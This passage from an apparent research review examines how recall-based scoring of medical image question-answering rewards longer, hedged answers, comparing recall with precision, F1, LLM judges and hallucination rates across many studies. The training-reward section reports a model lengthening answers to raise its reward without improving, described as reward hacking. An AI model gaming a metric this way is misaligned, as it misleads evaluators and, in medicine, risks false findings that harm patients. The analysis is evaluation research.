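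The thresholds work only if the model's probabilities are accurate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) illustrates this with simulated data and a measure of expected cost. When the probabilities were inaccurate, the threshold derived from the costs scored 0.604, while the best threshold scored 0.366 (lower is better). This complicates choosing which findings a model should report, but an evaluator can calculate the net benefit of finished answers without knowing any probabilities.

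Incomplete references make the penalty smaller still. If a share q of a model's unlisted claims are true, the penalty for an unlisted claim should average (1 − q)/k points. With the earlier estimates for rule-based labels and k set to 5, the penalty would be about 0.07 points for an unlisted cardiomegaly claim and about 0.19 for an unlisted atelectasis claim. The clinical and practical arguments both lower the penalty, but even together they don't remove it.

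### Which questions the argument fits

The clinical argument applies best to questions about abnormalities, because their reference lists can include urgent findings, but many of the labels are not urgent. Zhang and colleagues name atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion as the five most common findings in chest X-ray reports. None is in the chest section of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' list, which covers tension pneumothorax, a large clot in the lung's central arteries, air in the middle of the chest, and a large pericardial effusion that may be squeezing the heart. Some of the five can be serious, and severe edema can be an emergency, but a missed atelectasis rarely has the consequences the argument relies on.

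Recall doesn't put missed findings first when a question asks whether a finding is present, such as a pneumothorax on an X-ray, and the reference answer is simply "yes" or "no". A model that answers "no" when there is a pneumothorax, or "yes" when there is none, misses the reference label. Each error counts as one false negative, so the score penalizes a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm equally.

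View questions ask from which direction the X-ray was taken. No view is dangerous to miss, and naming the wrong one is a single mistake that involves no trade-off between false alarms and misses. These questions still count towards the overall score. With CCD, LLaVA-Med's recall on them rose from 24.95% to 26.04%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that information about likely symptoms helped the model infer the view. The improvement may be real, but it is unrelated to missing critical findings.

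For location questions, an extra claim can do as much harm as a missing one. If a pneumothorax is on the left, the answer "left or right" has full recall, but a doctor who needs to insert a chest drain still doesn't know which side to treat. An answer that gives only the wrong side is both a miss and a false alarm, and could lead to treatment on the healthy side.

Type and severity questions are less clear-cut, because urgency often depends on these details. The UK guidance lists a pneumothorax as critical only if it is under tension, and UAMS requires a call only if it is under tension or unsuspected. Understating severity could therefore delay treatment, while overstating it might only cause an unnecessary call.

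Recall also doesn't distinguish understating severity from overstating it. If the reference is "severe" and the answer is "mild", recall is zero, as it is when the two are reversed. The answer "mild, moderate or severe" gets full marks but doesn't help anyone decide how quickly to act. An evaluator who wanted to put patient safety first could penalize understating severity more than overstating it.

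Micro-averaging has the same problem, because it weights findings by how common they are, not by how critical. In the earlier example, a model with a recall of 73% found 72 of 90 opacities but only one of ten pneumothoraces. If each pneumothorax counted 20 times as much as an opacity, the model's recall would be (72 + 20)/(90 + 200), or 32%. An evaluator who didn't want to choose a weight could report recall for pneumothorax separately.

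## Measured effects of longer and hedged answers

The recall formula creates an incentive to add claims, but it doesn't show how much doing so changes scores in practice. For medical VQA, the evidence comes from a few studies that scored the same systems under both a lenient rule and a stricter one. In studies of medical text, researchers went further by varying the length of a model's answers or the scoring rule used to train it.

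### Recall and judged scores for the same systems

Wei and colleagues reported both recall and an LLM judge's score for MC-CoT, their system for answering questions about medical images. MC-CoT pairs a small image-reading model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with GPT-3.5, which takes only text as input. LLaVA writes a caption for the image. GPT-3.5 uses the caption to assign tasks, writes a guide to what LLaVA should look for, and composes the final answer from LLaVA's responses.

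The researchers changed one step at a time to measure its effect, testing each version on 2,219 open questions from PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. The averages below weight the three datasets equally.

| Version of MC-CoT | Average recall | Average judged score | PathVQA recall | PathVQA judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58.93 | 46.07 | 49.90 | 45.07 |
| LLaVA writes the final answer | 58.73 | 35.69 | 49.82 | 28.21 |
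| No guide | 58.23 | 38.85 | 49.11 | 32.64 |
| No caption | 57.65 | 40.60 | 48.71 | 39.95 |

The full system ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other three versions on recall is reversed in the judge's ranking. A developer who could keep only the guide or the caption would choose the caption based on recall but the guide based on the judge's ranking.

That disagreement comes entirely from PathVQA. On VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the two measures rank the version without the guide and the version without the caption in the same order. The difference in average recall is only 0.58 points, which could be due to chance. The version in which LLaVA writes the final answer is stronger evidence, because its recall is only 0.20 points below the full system's but its judged score is more than 10 points lower.

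Subtracting the judged score from recall doesn't measure inflation, because the two are on different scales. Recall is a percentage of words, while the judged score is a rescaled rating from 1 to 4. One system's judged score on PathVQA was 10.35, so a rating of 1 must convert to less than 25. If it converts to zero and the steps are equal, ratings of 2 and 3 convert to 33 and 67.

The judge gives a rating of 2, which is 33 on that scale, to answers that offer several guesses, including the right one. When the reference is "CT", the answer "CT or MRI" therefore gets 33 from the judge but 100% from token recall. A correct synonym can get 100 from the judge and zero from recall, so the difference between their average scores mixes errors in both directions.

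Rankings are easier to compare because the questions are the same and a higher number is supposed to mean better answers on both scales. But MC-CoT writes out its reasoning before its final answer, as does DDCoT, an earlier system that splits a question into smaller ones. Wei and colleagues removed this reasoning before calculating recall because they thought the extra length would make the comparison unfair. They don't describe removing it for the judge, so the judge may have received more text than the recall program.

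The two measures also disagree most on DDCoT, which ranked second on judged score and eleventh on recall among the 13 systems in the main comparison. The rank correlation between average recall and average judged score is 0.69 with DDCoT and 0.94 without it, so recall ranked most of the systems much as the judge did. However, recall could miss large differences. DDCoT's average recall was 50.99, almost the same as the 50.41 for LLaVA prompted to plan its answer and then solve the problem in steps, but their judged scores were 39.94 and 15.60.

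The researchers gave answers with several guesses a rating of 2 because they considered such guessing undesirable and had noticed that the model often did it when uncertain. They don't report how often it happened, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to hedging.

### A correct diagnosis first or somewhere on the list

*Revolution or risk?* (Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a direct measure of how much credit a list of alternatives can add. The researchers tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could read images, on 206 medical images with clear findings and known diagnoses. They gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Later in the same conversation, they asked whether other diagnoses were plausible.

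| Type of image | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis first or among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |
| CT | 17 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| MRI | 12 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
| Angiography (images of blood vessels) | 16 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| All | 60 of 206 (29.1%) | 131 of 206 (63.6%) |

GPT-4V's measured accuracy more than doubled when a correct diagnosis anywhere on its list of suggestions counted as correct. Recall-only scoring would have given the model this higher accuracy if it had put all of its suggestions in one answer.

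GPT-4V's first diagnosis was wrong for 146 images, and its alternatives included the right one for 71 of them, about half. A doctor might find those alternatives useful, depending on how many wrong diagnoses were also on the list. The study's measures don't include that number, so we can't calculate precision.

A correct diagnosis on the list also doesn't show that GPT-4V used the image. Without the patient's details, its first diagnosis was correct for only 17 of the 206 images. Huppertz and colleagues took 47 images that GPT-4V got right only after receiving those details, and repeated the question with the same details but a normal image of the same kind. GPT-4V correctly reported normal findings in only four of these cases. Much of its success probably came from matching diseases to the complaint.

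GPT-4V also rated its confidence from 0 to 10, but the ratings did not correlate significantly with accuracy. So even if the scoring rule had penalised unlikely guesses, GPT-4V might have been unable to identify which ones to leave out.

GPT-4V is an old model, and current models may put the right diagnosis first much more often. If so, the gap between the two columns would shrink, because listing more diagnoses adds credit only when the first one is wrong.

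### Asking the same model for longer answers

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to ask the same model for short and long answers to the same questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, using written cases and laboratory reports in Chinese, without images. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 cases.

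Physicians listed what a good answer should contain and weighted each item. A model's score is the share of the points it earns, which is similar to recall. Extra claims don't lower the score unless the answer makes one of the safety-critical errors listed for that case, which reduces the score for that case to zero.

Switching from the concise prompt to the detailed one raised median answer length from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from about 824 to 2,519 for Qwen. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters. At that rate, the added length would raise DeepSeek's score by 0.08 and Qwen's by 0.10. On the benchmark's standardized cases, second and seventh place were 0.09 apart.

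But not all of this increase is inflation. Zhao and colleagues point out that the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length. A model asked for detail may include a necessary test it would otherwise have left out, and it should get credit for that.

Adjusting the scores of all ten models for length left their order unchanged on the laboratory reports and changed it only slightly on the standardized cases. There, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place, while Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456. The adjustment is rough because it applies a rate measured on two models to all ten. It suggests that length can change the order of models with similar scores but doesn't explain most of the differences between these models.

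LLM judges may also favor longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines judges' ratings of written medical answers and conversations. For one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in rank, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. In six-turn conversations, the gain was 3.00 places. The longer answers may have been better, but using a judge to check recall doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length.

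*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares models by whether their captions of general images mention the objects on a reference list.

| Model | Typical length, smaller version | Object recall, smaller version | Object recall, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise model | About 30 tokens | 67.2% | 73.8% |
| Wordier model without step-by-step reasoning | About 60 tokens | 66.9% | 68.1% |
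| Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step | 170 tokens | 80.3% | 80.5% |

Doubling the length from 30 to 60 tokens did not increase recall, presumably because the additional words rarely named new objects. Qwen3.5 wrote much more and had the highest recall, but it differs from the others in more than length. The larger version of Qwen3.5 averaged 1,284 tokens, more than seven times as many as the smaller one, with almost the same recall. On another caption test, which measures precision, long lists of objects lowered the score.

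### Matching words without answering the question

Even short answers can benefit from word matching. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, tested ways of choosing which parts of a patient's text-only health record a language model should read. With each method, the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 83 questions under instructions to be brief.

The word-overlap measure counts an answer as correct if it contains at least half of the expected words, so it is token recall with a 50% threshold. The main measure was an LLM judge, which decided whether each answer was correct given the question and the relevant evidence from the record.

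| How the program chose the text | Correct by word overlap | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, which rescores the results of a keyword search | 8 of 83 (9.6%) | 1 of 83 (1.2%) |
| Basu's own method | 7 of 83 (8.4%) | 21 of 83 (25.3%) |

The cross-encoder scores slightly higher than Basu's method on word overlap, but the judge rates Basu's method much higher. One question was whether a patient took lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Given the cross-encoder's text, the model replied that the medication assessment section mentioned lisinopril. The reply passed the overlap test because it contained the drug's name, but it didn't state whether the patient took it.

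The groups are small, especially when Basu divides the questions by where the evidence appears in the record. The largest difference, 44.4% against 0%, comes from four answers out of nine. A second LLM judge also found only one correct answer with the cross-encoder's text, but no clinician checked the marks.

Overlap accepted some wrong answers, but it also rejected many answers from Basu's method that the judge accepted. Adlakha and colleagues found that recall agreed fairly well with human markers, but most answers in their study were correct. In Basu's test, nearly all of the cross-encoder's answers were wrong, so a few accidental matches were enough to multiply its score.

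This result provides little evidence about the effect of length or extra claims, because the answers were meant to be short and the lisinopril reply contained no false finding.

### Training with and without a penalty for errors

The incentive matters most when developers train a model on the score, because training changes the model's answers to raise that score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

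In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards for open, text-only medical questions. Their 5,166 training questions had an average of about 11 criteria each, most of them describing something a good answer should say. An LLM judge marked the answer on each criterion.

- The binary reward gives 1 point for a criterion the answer meets and 0 otherwise.
- The three-state reward gives 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content.

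Suppose there are three criteria. One answer gets two right and one wrong, while a shorter answer gets one right and doesn't address the others. The binary reward is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. The three-state reward is 1/3 for both, because the first answer's error cancels one of its correct points.

The binary reward, like recall, favours every guess. Under the three-state reward, a claim with probability p of being right has an expected gain of p − (1 − p) points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

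The binary reward in this experiment measured more than recall, because each question also had two general criteria, on factual correctness and appropriateness. An answer could therefore still lose a point for a false claim. Both versions also penalized answers longer than 6,144 tokens.

| Result | Binary reward | Three-state reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in the last tenth of training | 5,223 tokens | 4,738 tokens |
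| Average score on six medical tests | 49.26 | 51.51 |
| HealthBench-Hard (open questions) | 32.71 | 36.40 |
| PubMedQA (questions with fixed answer choices) | 64.80 | 71.60 |

With the binary reward, the model wrote answers about 10% longer and did worse on the medical tests. The binary runs also reached higher rewards late in training, at 0.780–0.802 compared with 0.751–0.753. Zhu and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. They think longer answers covered more criteria and so received more credit, even when some of the added content was unsupported.

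The difference in rewards is weak evidence for this because the scales are different. A wrong statement scores 0 on the binary scale and −1 on the three-state scale, so an answer's binary reward exceeds its three-state reward by the share of criteria it gets wrong. If the models had written identical answers with errors on 3–5% of the criteria, the difference in scales would have produced the whole gap.

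The lengths and test scores are better evidence, but they come from one training run for each reward. About half of the gain in the medical average comes from PubMedQA. At least four of the six tests have fixed answer choices, so they don't directly measure whether the model makes fewer false claims in free text. HealthBench-Hard is a more direct test of this because an LLM judge grades open answers, and the score rose by 3.69 points.

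Penalising errors didn't prevent very long answers either. During training, 556 answers reached the length limit with the three-state reward and 510 with the binary one. The full ConRub-Med method also has a judge compare pairs of answers when all the answers in a group receive the same reward. This reduced the average length to 4,481 tokens and the number of cut-off answers to 387, while the medical average rose only slightly, to 51.76.

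### Rewards based on F1 or a short final answer

Another way to discourage extra claims is to use F1 as the reward. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, again without images. An LLM split each conversation and note into short factual claims. Recall was the share of the conversation's claims that the note supported, and precision was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported.

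| Test set and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations, precision | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Held-out conversations, recall | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| ACI-Bench (a separate dataset), precision | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| ACI-Bench, recall | 65.2% | 69.7% |

The notes became more complete without becoming less accurate. F1 after training was about 78% on the held-out conversations, so under the earlier rule a claim more than about 39% likely to be right would still have been worth adding. The notes evidently didn't gain many such weak claims, because the conversations supported about 90% of their content.

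The reward was built from these same measures, so some improvement was to be expected. As a separate check, GPT-5 compared notes written before and after training. It chose the later notes more often for completeness and brevity, chose each about equally often for factuality, and counted fewer hallucinated statements in the later notes. But Jhaveri and colleagues didn't train a version on recall alone, so their results don't show how far precision would have fallen without the penalty.

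Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, trained a model on medical images as well as text, using a weighted sum of four rewards:

- An LLM judge decides whether the final answer matches the reference, yes or no.
- A second program converts the answer and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives credit if the two are similar enough.
- A format check confirms that the model has put its reasoning and its final answer in separate, marked sections.
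- A modality check confirms that the model has named the right type of image, such as CT or X-ray.

The first two rewards apply only to the final answer, which is meant to be concise. The model can reason at length beforehand, but the judge gives no credit for correct findings mentioned there. This removes much of the advantage of long descriptions without imposing a word limit. Wei and colleagues similarly leave reasoning out of recall, but here the exclusion also affects what the model learns.

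A judge making yes/no decisions can also distinguish a hedge from a restatement. For the reference "Low perfusion", the judge used in testing accepted "Low blood flow or less perfusion", whose two halves mean the same thing. A judge could reject "low or high perfusion", which would get a full score under token recall.

However, this reward doesn't count how many claims in the final answer are false. If the answer contains the right diagnosis and one false detail, the judge has to accept or reject the whole answer. Only the modality check targets a specific kind of false claim, since an answer that describes an X-ray as a CT scan loses the modality credit.

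The 8-billion-parameter version of MediX-R1 scored 70.3% on SLAKE, 59.6% on VQA-RAD and 45.5% on PathVQA. Google's 27-billion-parameter medical model, MedGemma, scored 63.4%, 58.5% and 32.2%. Qwen3 models judged answers both in training and in these tests, so part of the gain may come from learning what such judges accept. Mullappilly and colleagues report that combining rewards reduced reward hacking compared with using a single one. However, none of the four rewards is a recall score, so the experiment doesn't directly test recall-only scoring.

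### False claims and harmless detail

None of these studies shows how much of the inflation in medical VQA comes from false claims and how much from harmless detail. When a longer answer raises recall, the unmatched words could correctly describe the view, report a true finding that the reference omits, or name a disease the patient doesn't have.

Longer answers contain hallucinations more often, at least for chest X-rays. In *HalluCXR* (2026), answers with a hallucination average 1,297 characters, against 402 for answers without one. If we pick one answer of each kind at random, the hallucinated one is longer about 78% of the time. But answers to targeted questions, the kind most like those in VQA-RAD and SLAKE, are all short, so length is a poor guide to hallucination and the figure is only 45%, slightly below chance.

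Longer answers can be more likely to contain a false claim even if the additional claims are as reliable as the first ones. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with three claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 12 has a 46% chance, although the expected share of false claims is the same. *HalluCXR*'s comparison also mixes different kinds of questions, and those that call for long answers may be harder.

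*HEDGE* (2025) comes closer to the experiment needed, because it gives the same models different instructions about answer length on VQA-RAD and on KvasirVQA-x1, a set of questions about images of the digestive tract. However, it studies how easily a program can detect hallucinations, and finds this hardest when models answer in one full sentence. This result doesn't show how recall changes with length or whether the added claims are true.

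MC-CoT instructed its judge to assume that the image showed exactly what the reference answer said and nothing more. The judge therefore had no way to distinguish false claims from harmless detail, such as true findings that the reference omitted, so a low judged score doesn't necessarily mean that the answer was false.

Huppertz and colleagues had radiologists compare GPT-4V's statements with the images and found 258 fabricated findings in 412 responses. Giving GPT-4V the patient's details raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 8.3% to 29.1%, but the number of fabricated findings fell only from 142 to 116. The researchers didn't vary answer length, so their count doesn't measure how many fabrications a longer answer adds.

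To separate the two sources of inflation, researchers would have to ask one model for short and long answers about the same images, calculate recall for both, and have radiologists check every claim that appears only in the long version.

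## What recall leaves unknown about hallucination

Suppose two systems describe the same 100 chest X-rays, and the references list 200 findings in total. Each system names 140 of the 200. System A also names 20 findings that the patients don't have, and System B names 400 such findings.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference findings named | 140 | 140 |
| Reference findings missed | 60 | 60 |
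| False claims | 20 | 400 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| F1 with false positives left out | 82% | 82% |
| Precision | 88% | 26% |
| Ordinary F1 | 78% | 38% |

Systems A and B have the same recall, but one in eight of System A's claims is false, compared with about three in four of System B's. Whenever recall is above zero, the share of false claims could be anything from zero to just under 100%.

If an evaluator also published how many findings each system named, 160 and 540, readers could calculate each system's precision by dividing 140 by its total.

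### When recall does reveal errors

At a recall of 70%, each system still missed 60 findings. Every miss is an error, and some are also false statements. If a model says "the lungs are clear" when the reference lists an opacity, it loses recall for a claim that the image contradicts.

Recall is most informative about false claims when each answer makes as many claims as its reference has items, because precision then equals recall. Over 100 questions with one-item references and one-claim answers, a recall of 70% means 30 false positives. Many questions in VQA-RAD and SLAKE have one-item references, so recall is a reasonable guide to false claims on those questions if the model also makes one claim per answer.

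The link weakens as answers get longer. If the same model made three claims per answer and still matched 70 references, it would have 230 false positives and a precision of 23%.

### How CCD steers an answer

The gap matters most for methods meant to reduce hallucination, such as Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD), which changes how a model chooses each word and requires no retraining.

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. CCD adjusts these probabilities using its image classifier's estimates for 14 chest conditions.

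In the first stage, CCD puts the conditions that the classifier rates above 50% into an extra instruction, such as "Attention to the following clinical instructions: Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly". The model then calculates the next token's probabilities with and without the instruction, and CCD combines the two:

first-stage score = (1 − α) × log(probability without) + α × log(probability with)

With the default α of 0.5, this is a geometric mean. If "edema" has a probability of 4% without the instruction and 36% with it, the combined value is 12%, before CCD rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

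The second stage adds β × log(s / (1 − s)) to the score of each condition's name, where s is the classifier's probability for that condition and β is also 0.5 by default. Zhang and colleagues cap the odds, s / (1 − s), at 10 to 1 in either direction so that the classifier can't completely override the model.

If the classifier rates edema at 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the weight of "edema" doubles. If it rates pneumothorax at 2%, the odds are lower than the cap allows, so CCD divides the weight of "pneumothorax" by about 3.2, the square root of 10. This stage therefore raises the weight of findings that the classifier rates as likely, as well as lowering the weight of unsupported ones.

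### What CCD's question-answering test can detect

CCD can change the findings in an answer in four ways.

| Change to the answer | Recall | Number of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a finding that is in the reference | Rises | Unchanged |
| Adds a false finding | Unchanged | Rises |
| Removes a false finding | Unchanged | Falls |
| Removes a finding that is in the reference | Falls | Unchanged |

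The third row describes the purpose of the second stage. A method that removed every hallucination and changed nothing else would therefore not improve recall on a list of findings. If it also removed one correct finding, it would score lower than the unmodified model.

Questions about whether a finding is present are a partial exception, because a false "yes" lowers recall on them. But the second stage adjusts the names of conditions rather than "yes" and "no", so its effect on these answers would be indirect.

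CCD raised LLaVA-Med's overall recall on Medical-CXR-VQA by about three points. The answers therefore mentioned more of the reference labels, but the number of hallucinations could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately on questions, so we can't tell which one produced the gain.

### Stronger evidence from CCD's reports

The tests on written reports are much better evidence, because they use measures that count false positives. On MIMIC-CXR, CCD raised LLaVA-Med's CheXbert-F1 for five common findings from 25.78 to 42.30.

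Zhang and colleagues also tested each stage separately on reports, using MAIRA-2, a model built for report writing.

| Version of MAIRA-2 | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 conditions | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without CCD | 16.14 | 10.57 | 16.23 |
| First stage only | 21.02 | 11.47 | 18.78 |
| Second stage only | 19.02 | 12.06 | 16.71 |
| Both stages | 27.05 | 16.02 | 19.01 |

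Each stage helps on its own, and together they do better on all three measures. When the researchers replaced the classifier's output with random values, the five-finding score was 16.46, almost the same as without CCD, so the gain depends on what the classifier detects in the image.

These results still don't show how many false claims CCD prevented. Suppose the references contain 100 findings. A system that names 30 of them and makes 12 false claims has an F1 of 42.3%, and so does a system that names 45 and makes 68 false claims. Unlike recall, F1 does at least limit how many false claims a system can have made. In this example, the limit is about 273.

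The classifier also predicts the same 14 conditions that CheXbert checks, which gives CCD an advantage on that measure. LLaVA-Med's RadGraph-F1, which covers a wider range of findings and relations, rose only from 7.59 to 8.07. Models that already did well gained little. The five-finding score rose from 59.46 to 60.02 for Libra and from 58.21 to 58.22 for LLaVA-Rad. All of these measures are automatic, and the researchers acknowledge that radiologists should review the output.

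### VGS-Decoding and open-ended recall

*VGS-Decoding* (Kolli, Dukre and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to hallucination but also relies on recall to score open questions. The method shows the model two copies of an image, one of them blurred with noise. If a word becomes less likely with the noisy copy, the model was probably using the image to choose it. If the word stays just as likely or becomes more likely, it may come from language patterns the model has learned.

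The method gives each token a visual grounding score:

VGS = (P clear − P noisy) / (P clear + P noisy)

With default settings, it then multiplies the token's original probability by 1 + VGS. Suppose the model is choosing between "left" and "right". "Left" has a probability of 30% on the clear image and 45% on the noisy one, while "right" has 28% and 12%. The VGS is −0.2 for "left" and 0.4 for "right", so the weights become 24% and 39%, and the model switches to "right".

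MedGemma's open-ended token recall on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, rose from 25.97% to 34.95% with this method. As with CCD, the gain shows that the answers contain more of the reference words, but not whether they contain fewer false claims.

Kolli and colleagues also report accuracy on closed questions, where a wrong "yes" lowers the score. MedGemma's accuracy rose from 73.55% to 82.91%, which is better evidence that the method reduces errors. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), an older method in the same comparison, raised MedGemma's open-ended recall from 25.97% to 29.38% but lowered its closed-question accuracy from 73.55% to 68.76%. Judged by recall alone, VCD would have looked like an improvement. The two scores come from different questions, so both changes could be real.

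The paper's "overall accuracy" combines the two measures, weighted by the number of questions of each type. On MIMIC-Diff-VQA, 64% of the questions are open, so recall carries most of the weight.

### Recall and hallucination rates for the same systems

Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025) measured both recall and false claims in *MedHEval*. In one test, models write reports on 490 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. A program extracts the findings from each generated report and from the radiologist's reference report. The hallucination rate, known as CHAIR, is the share of the model's findings that aren't in the radiologist's report, or one minus precision.

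| Model | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 33.93% | 6.88% |
| GPT-4o | 33.73% | 11.99% |
| LLaVA-Med | 25.17% | 20.85% |
| RadFM | 24.66% | 6.89% |

CheXagent and GPT-4o have almost the same recall, but GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 1.7 times as high. LLaVA-Med and RadFM also have similar recall, and LLaVA-Med's rate is three times RadFM's. A radiologist can leave a true finding out of a report, so some findings counted as hallucinations may be correct, but such omissions are unlikely to explain a threefold difference on the same images.

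Chang and colleagues then applied seven methods for reducing hallucination to LLaVA-Med. Like CCD, these methods change how the model writes without retraining it.

| Method | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.17% | 20.85% |
| AVISC | 31.29% | 22.21% |
| DAMRO | 31.21% | 19.30% |
| PAI | 29.51% | 27.31% |
| DoLa | 29.00% | 24.31% |
| OPERA | 27.55% | 16.39% |
| VCD | 24.23% | 20.15% |
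| M3ID | 22.87% | 20.69% |

Five of the methods raised recall, but three of them also raised the hallucination rate. PAI raised recall by more than four points, which would look like success if judged by recall alone, but it also raised the share of false findings by more than six points. OPERA had the lowest hallucination rate but only the fifth-highest recall. VCD and M3ID slightly reduced hallucination but would look like failures on recall.

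Recall was more useful for comparing different models than versions of the same model. Across all 11 models, those with higher recall tended to have lower hallucination rates (rank correlation 0.55). Across the eight versions of LLaVA-Med in the table, the relationship was slightly reversed (−0.29). Both groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that interprets X-rays better can report more real findings and fewer false ones, while a change to one model's writing style may only make it list more findings.

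A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model could achieve it by saying very little. Chang and colleagues therefore report recall as well.

### Free-text questions about medical knowledge

MedHEval also includes 2,317 open questions on what a finding means or what may have caused it. In one example, a model correctly describes a consolidation but then gives asthma and pleural effusion as possible causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each answer with a reference and rated its hallucination from 0 (none) to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with those of two human annotators.

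| Model | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | Hallucination rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.24 | 47.77 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 41.30 | 43.52 | 1.76 |
| LLaVA-Med | 40.68 | 41.44 | 1.92 |

METEOR measures word overlap using both precision and recall, but gives recall much more weight. GPT-4o has the lowest hallucination rating but ranks fifth of the 11 models on METEOR, behind both versions of LLaVA-Med. It ranks first on ROUGE-1. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, which could favour GPT-4o's wording, but any such advantage wasn't enough to put GPT-4o first on METEOR.

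In the third part of MedHEval, models interpret an X-ray together with the patient's history. MedHEval separates these tasks because errors can come from misreading the image, lacking medical knowledge or ignoring the patient's context. On closed questions, PAI reduced errors in reading images but didn't reduce LLaVA-Med's errors on knowledge questions.

*ClinHallu* (2026) gives each question a reference for each of three steps: recognising what is in the image, recalling relevant knowledge and combining the two. A scorer can then look for the step where an error began, whereas a recall score for the final answer would show at most that something was missing. The weakest step differed between datasets.

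### Paired questions about absent findings

Another way to detect hallucination is to ask about something that isn't in the image. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with the ProbMed dataset, which has 57,132 yes/no questions about 6,303 images. The dataset pairs each question whose answer is "yes" with one about an organ, condition or position that doesn't apply to the image. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

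The researchers also wrote matching questions for 118 VQA-RAD questions whose answer was "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on the originals but get none of the pairs right. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1 | 30 | 87 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 18 | 78 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 35 | 18 |
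| Coin flips (expected) | 29.5 | 59 | 29.5 |

LLaVA-v1 got both questions right in only 30 pairs, about as many as expected from coin flips, although its 62% accuracy on individual questions seems better than guessing. It got exactly one right in 87 pairs, which would often happen if it gave the same answer to both.

On ProbMed, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.31% on individual questions and 55.60% on pairs, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5's was 68.41% and 40.19%. Yan and colleagues present these drops as evidence that the models are unreliable, but much of the drop is expected because getting two questions right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would get about 58% of the pairs right, close to the actual figure. The same calculation for LLaVA-Med-v1.5 gives 47%, so its lower actual figure is better evidence that it has trouble telling present findings from absent ones.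 The scoring code can also misread "no" in longer replies, which makes the results less certain for models that answer in sentences.

*MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on absent findings separately. In one of its six tasks, the model must say whether a chest X-ray shows a particular abnormality. The non-hallucination rate is the share of absent abnormalities that the model doesn't claim to see.

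| Model | Non-hallucination rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 4.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4V | 32.4% | 47.1% |
| CheXagent | 37.8% | 52.6% |

LLaVA reported almost every absent abnormality it was asked about. Its recall on the abnormalities that were present could still be close to 100%, because a model that always answers "yes" misses none of them. Even F1 differs little between LLaVA and CheXagent. If a third of the questions were about abnormalities that were present, answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 50%. Like recall, F1 can therefore hide errors that questions about absent findings reveal.

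Yes/no questions don't replace checking free-text answers. A model might correctly answer "no" when asked about a pneumothorax and still invent one when asked to describe the image. Gu and colleagues test for this by having models write reports on 200 chest X-rays. CheXagent had the lowest hallucination rate, 46.1%, and GPT-4V's was 66.5%.

CheXagent's rate in MedHEval was only 6.88%, although both tests use MIMIC-CXR images and the CHAIR measure. The two studies use different programs to label findings and may average their results differently. Each rate can help compare models within its own study, but neither is a reliable estimate of how often CheXagent hallucinates in general.

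### False premises and suggestions

Test questions usually rest on correct assumptions. A question such as "Where is the pleural effusion?" comes with an image that shows one, so recall only measures whether the model finds it. MedVH also includes questions about features that the image doesn't show, and gives the model an option to reject the question. CheXagent correctly answered 54.0% of the questions with correct assumptions but recognised only 18.2% of those with false ones. GPT-4V scored 18.6% and 35.6% respectively.

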